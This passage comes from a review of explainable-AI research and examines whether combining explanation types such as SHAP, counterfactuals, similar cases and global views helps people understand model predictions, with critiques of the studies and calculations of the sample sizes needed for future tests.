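The argument for combining types of explanation is that each leaves a gap another could fill. For instance, similar scans might hint at what the network recognised in the area that a heatmap highlights. Cau and Spano recommend combining types for this reason, although each of their participants saw at most one. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) cites two systems by Bhattacharya and colleagues that already do so. One is a tool for monitoring diabetes risk that combines explanations to support "what if" questions, and the other uses several kinds of explanation to help people steer a model.

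One argument against combining explanations is that they take more effort to read, and people who already skim one are unlikely to study three. This may be why Hase and Bansal's composite of four explanations barely improved understanding on the income data.

Explanations can also seem to contradict one another when all of them are true. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by the months since they last missed a payment (a) and the percentage of their credit limit they have not used (b):

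score = 50 + 2(a − 10) + 0.5(b − 40)

The average applicant has a = 10 and b = 40, and the bank approves scores of at least 50. An applicant with a = 10 and b = 20 scores 40, so the bank rejects the application.

| Explanation | What it shows | Feature that seems to matter |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | a contributed 0 points, b contributed −10 | Unused credit |
| Counterfactual (smallest total change) | Approved after 5 more months without a missed payment | Missed payments |
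| Response curves | 2 points per extra month, 0.5 per extra percentage point | Missed payments |

SHAP compares this applicant with the average one, while the other two explanations describe possible changes. A user who doesn't know this has to decide which explanation to believe, and may be tempted to keep a favourite and ignore the others.

### Similar cases with highlighted areas

Medical students rated "why" and "what else" explanations highest, so the two are an obvious pair to show together. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, tested a version of this combination with 274 people, who had to name the bird in each of 12 photographs. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. One group saw only the suggestion. Each of the other groups also saw a SHAP heatmap, the two most similar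 training photographs, or those photographs with SHAP heatmaps added. The AI was right on seven of the 12 birds.

| Support | Final accuracy | Gain over first answer | Wrong answers corrected when the AI was right | Right answers kept when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 66.9% | 7.2 points | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Heatmap | 65.5% | 4.1 points | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 65.4% | 7.3 points | 49.0% | 79.3% |
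| Both | 63.4% | 5.5 points | 50.4% | 72.7% |

The group with both explanations had the lowest final accuracy. Its standardised mean difference (SMD) from the group with suggestions only was −0.21. It also started slightly lower, so the difference in gains was smaller, at −0.15. Both differences may be due to chance, because if the four groups were about equal in size, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.5 or more.

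The last column is harder to dismiss, because people with both explanations gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one much more often than people with suggestions only (SMD −0.56). They also did so slightly more often than people with similar photographs alone (−0.21). The AI's correct advice helped them fix hardly any more of their own mistakes.

This may be partly because Casolin and colleagues left the species names off the similar photographs, to keep the amount of information equal across conditions. With names, people could have noticed when a similar photograph showed a different species from the one the AI had suggested. By contrast, in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), similar cases helped people and AI together outperform either alone, while feature-based explanations did not.

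Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, tested a closely related pair of explanation types. Their method finds the area of a picture that most influenced the network's label, then searches 50 similar training pictures for the best-matching important area and draws a box around each. They showed 163 people 24 wrongly labelled pictures, plus eight correctly labelled ones as attention checks. Every picture came with a similar training picture, and half of the wrongly labelled ones also had boxes. Participants rated how much they agreed that the label was correct, from 1 to 5.

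The researchers divided the 24 mistakes into two sets, and each person saw one set with boxes and the other without. Their main significant result is that, when shown with boxes, pictures in set B got higher ratings than pictures in set A (1.93 versus 1.77). But this compares different pictures with the same kind of explanation. Kenny and colleagues note that set B got higher ratings in general, so the result does not show that the boxes had any effect.

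A later analysis does compare boxes with no boxes, but only for four pictures in set B whose wrong labels people found fairly plausible, such as a pie decorated with lemons that the network called "lemon". Boxes raised the average rating of these labels from 2.83 to 3.04, an SMD of about 0.28. The p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07. The researchers also chose these pictures after seeing the ratings.

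Kenny and colleagues interpret the higher ratings as better calibration, because the box showed people that the network had looked at the lemons. This interpretation is reasonable for a picture that does contain lemons, but in a hospital, a second explanation that makes a wrong label seem more plausible could be dangerous. The researchers tested the effect of the boxes only on wrong labels, so their results can't show whether the boxes helped people tell right labels from wrong ones.

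### One prediction and the whole model

Another option is to combine a local explanation with a global one, so that users can see whether the reason for one prediction is typical of the model. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), 78 people tried to predict an image network's output. Some had no explanation, some had a global explanation based on named concepts, and some had the global explanation plus a local one for each image. The last group predicted 82% of the outputs correctly, significantly more than the group with only the global explanation.

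No group saw only local explanations, so those alone may have produced the gain. A local explanation can also reveal the answer when it explains the same image people are asked about. Hase and Bansal designed their tests to avoid this problem.

Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, compared showing global and local explanations together with showing each alone. Their system recommended computer science papers using a linear model, not a deep network. The global explanation listed the 80 terms that most influenced the recommendations, and the local one gave two to four terms for a single paper. In the first of two studies with 30 researchers each, people shown both explanations felt more able to explain how the system should change, but the difference was no longer significant after a correction for the number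 of comparisons.

The second study again suggested that the pair was better for this purpose, but that the global explanation alone was better for quickly finding irrelevant recommendations and relevant papers that the system had missed. The best number of explanations may therefore depend on the user's task. Radensky and colleagues also found that nine of the 30 people in the first study forgot about the local explanations or rarely used them, though an interface flaw may have been partly responsible.

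### Examples joined to counterfactual steps

Users of the displays above mostly had to work out for themselves how the explanations fitted together. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) joins two types into one argument, using a method from property valuation. An estate agent might start with the price of a similar house, then adjust it for each difference from the house they are valuing. *Comparables XAI* does the same with an AI model's predictions, changing one feature of the similar house at a time until it matches the house being valued.

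One of their displays starts with a house priced at $600,000. Reducing the living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet lowers the estimate by $76,800, and improving the condition from 3 to 4 adds $2,800. Moving the house 0.05 miles closer to the city centre adds $44,800, for a final estimate of about $570,700. The last step is suspicious because 0.05 miles is only about 80 metres. Either the model's estimates change very steeply with distance there, or the steps fit the model poorly. A list of similar houses would not have shown this problem.

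In the main experiment, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries from one to four similar cases. One group saw only the cases, a second also saw a linear regression fitted to them, and a third saw each case with straight-line adjustments. The last group saw step-by-step adjustments that followed the curves of the AI model. For each estimate, participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value.

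People with step-by-step adjustments had significantly smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than the other three groups. Straight-line adjustments were no better than similar cases alone, so adding a second kind of information was not enough. But in tests without people, the step-by-step method had also produced the most accurate estimates. The display averaged these into a single figure, so participants could have improved by copying that figure without following any of the steps. A group that saw only the final figure would have shown how much the steps helped.

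People made fewer errors when they saw two or three example cases instead of one, but errors rose again with four. In an earlier study with 25 students, some found the step-by-step display overwhelming. One said that after a few practice cases he trusted the adjusted prices and felt too lazy to open the steps, which could lead to overreliance.

Letting users make the changes themselves can be even more demanding. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. In one version, participants could use six menus to change features such as wing colour and see how the prediction and explanation changed. Each menu had two options, which made 64 birds possible. Half of the participants found this overwhelming. In 61 of 72 trials, participants tried one change at a time and undid it before trying the next.

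Still, six of the sixteen people who had been confused by a static chart of concepts worked out what it meant by editing the bird and watching the chart change. The interactive explanation helped them because they could use it to test their reading of the static one.

### A dashboard that reinforced mistakes

Placing several explanations side by side gives users no such test. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi studied what happens in interviews with nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. The three researchers had worked on the earlier experiment in which people misread true explanations. Here, a small neural network had given an applicant called Alex a credit score of 31 out of 100, below the 50 needed for approval. Participants saw three explanations one at a time:

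- a bar chart of SHAP values
- a counterfactual
- curves showing how Alex's score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same, known as individual conditional expectation (ICE)

For each explanation, participants had to say which features had affected the score most, whether a feature had raised or lowered it, what would happen if the feature increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No explanation contained the answers to all four questions. Participants usually read the explanations correctly, but when an answer was missing they tended to make up a rule for finding it. All nine used the steepness or shape of the ICE curves to rank the features, and seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important. The invented bank example shows why both rules can fail, because SHAP attributes none of the rejection to missed payments, even though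 that feature has the steeper curve and is the only one in the counterfactual.

Participants then saw all three explanations together on a dashboard, which contained the answers to all four questions. Many kept using the explanation they had found most intuitive. One person had mistakenly ranked the features from the ICE curves, noticed that the SHAP chart seemed to agree and took this as proof that the curves could be used for ranking. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP chart and ignored it, so the disagreement between explanations did not correct the mistaken method.

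An ordinary chatbot that answered questions with the right explanation did not reliably help either. One participant read about the SHAP chart and still insisted on using the curves to find out which features mattered. Xuan and colleagues concluded that people first need to learn why their reading of the original explanation was wrong. Nine interviews can show how such mistakes arise but are too few to estimate how common they are among dashboard users.

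### A chatbot that starts with the limits

Xuan and colleagues therefore built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that compares each question with a written list of what the current explanation can and cannot show. If someone looking at ICE curves asks which feature mattered most, the chatbot explains that the curves change one feature at a time and do not measure how much each contributed to the current score. It then shows a SHAP chart and explains why it suits the question. A language model interprets the questions and writes the replies, but separate software computes the explanations.

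In an online experiment, 316 people each started with either a SHAP chart or ICE curves. For each type of explanation, one group saw only the explanation with a short note, another had a chatbot that only stated the explanation's limits, and a third had the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants. All participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

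| | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated, then another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP: questions the chart could answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP: questions it could not answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE: questions the curves could not answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

On questions the explanation could not answer, the full Navigator improved accuracy by 37 percentage points for SHAP and 44 for ICE. It also beat the chatbot that only stated limits, by 16 points for SHAP and 26 for ICE. All four differences were significant.

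Xuan and colleagues do not report standard deviations for these scores, but the smallest possible SMDs can be calculated from the averages. If a group's average score is p on a scale from 0 to 1, its standard deviation cannot exceed √(p(1 − p)). The Navigator's SMD is therefore at least 0.80 for SHAP and 1.02 for ICE compared with the explanation alone, and at least 0.33 and 0.55 compared with stating the limits. These effects are large for this field, where Haag's average for decision accuracy is 0.09.

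The overall scores reported for SHAP, 49.3% with the explanation alone and 76.0% with the Navigator, are inconsistent with the separate results, which imply about 44% and 72%. The gain is about 27 points either way.

With the Navigator, people also did better on questions the chart could answer. They should have done worse on those if they had simply chosen "cannot tell" more often after hearing a chatbot say "this chart cannot show that." A more serious concern is that the experiment partly prepared people for the test, because the chatbot's list of limits included the mistakes from the interviews and the test asked about the same kinds of mistake.

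The experiment also had no dashboard group and no group whose chatbot supplied a second explanation without stating limits, so it can't show whether the second explanation would have helped by itself. The only evidence that it wouldn't comes from the interviews. The test measured whether people understood a chart, not whether they could predict the network's output or make better decisions. Even people using the Navigator got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

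Participants' ratings would have been a misleading measure of their understanding. The Navigator did not significantly change how easy people found the explanations. Among people who saw SHAP charts, those told only about the limits understood the chart better than those without a chatbot, but rated it as less detailed.

### How to test which combinations work

Herm and colleagues' five types of explanation can be combined into 10 pairs and 10 triplets. Testing all of them would take a very large number of people if the effects are as small as Haag's average.

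The required number follows from the uncertainty of an SMD. With n people in each of two groups, its standard error is about √(2/n) when the effect is small. To be significant at the 5% level, a result must be 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that threshold 80% of the time (80% power), the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors away. So

SMD = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / SMD²

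Detecting a standardized mean difference of 0.09 would take about 1,940 people per group (2 × 7.85 / 0.0081). Testing ten pairs and ten triplets of explanation types, along with five single types and AI-only support, would take 26 groups and about 50,000 people. Even then, with 20 combinations tested, a useless one could easily look helpful by chance.

Even 1,940 people per group may be too few, because 0.09 is the average gain from adding an explanation to a prediction, and a second explanation will probably add less. If it adds half as much, each group needs four times as many people, about 7,750.

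It makes more sense to test a few pairs of explanation types that have a specific reason to work, and three seem worthwhile. Comparing each pair with each of its parts alone is important, because a pair that beats AI-only support may owe its success to just one part.

Showing similar cases together with counterfactual steps has had the most encouraging results so far, at least for estimating prices and salaries. A test of this combination should include a group that sees only the final adjusted estimate, to find out whether the steps help.

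**A heatmap with similar cases** has the least encouraging results, but it is the pair a hospital is most likely to choose based on ratings. The similar cases should show their true labels so that users can see when the labels conflict with the prediction.

**Showing a local explanation with a global one** could help users notice that a network relies on the same irrelevant feature every time, such as the printed label in the invented hospital example. This pair suits people who assess a model before others use it, so a test of the pair should ask them to find a planted fault.

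Testing "why" and "why not" explanations together can be left for later, because the two pictures contain almost the same information. Tests of three explanations together can also be left until some pair has worked better than either of its explanations alone.

These three pairs use four types of explanation. The basic design has eight groups, with four for single types, three for pairs and one for AI-only support.

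| Smallest SMD worth detecting | People per group | People in eight groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1,940 | 15,500 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 3,144 |
| 0.50 | 63 | 504 |

Recruiting 15,500 radiologists to detect a gain of 0.09 is impractical, and a gain that small may not justify a more complicated display. A hospital that cared only about gains of 0.20 or more could test for them with about 3,100 participants, which is still far more than any experiment on combinations has had.

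Researchers could recruit fewer people by first giving everyone a short test without AI and adjusting the results for skill. If scores on this test and the main test have a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies the required number of people by 1 − r². The figures from the bird experiment imply correlations of 0.63 to 0.88 between people's first and final accuracy. Both sets of answers were about the same photographs, so a separate test would probably predict final accuracy less well. With a correlation of 0.6, the 1,940 people per group would fall to about 1,240.

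The test also needs enough wrong AI predictions to measure their effect separately. In the bird experiment, people's final accuracy was only 3.5 points lower with the pair than with suggestions alone, but when the AI was wrong, the share of right answers they kept was 16 points lower. A study that reported only overall accuracy would have missed most of the harm.
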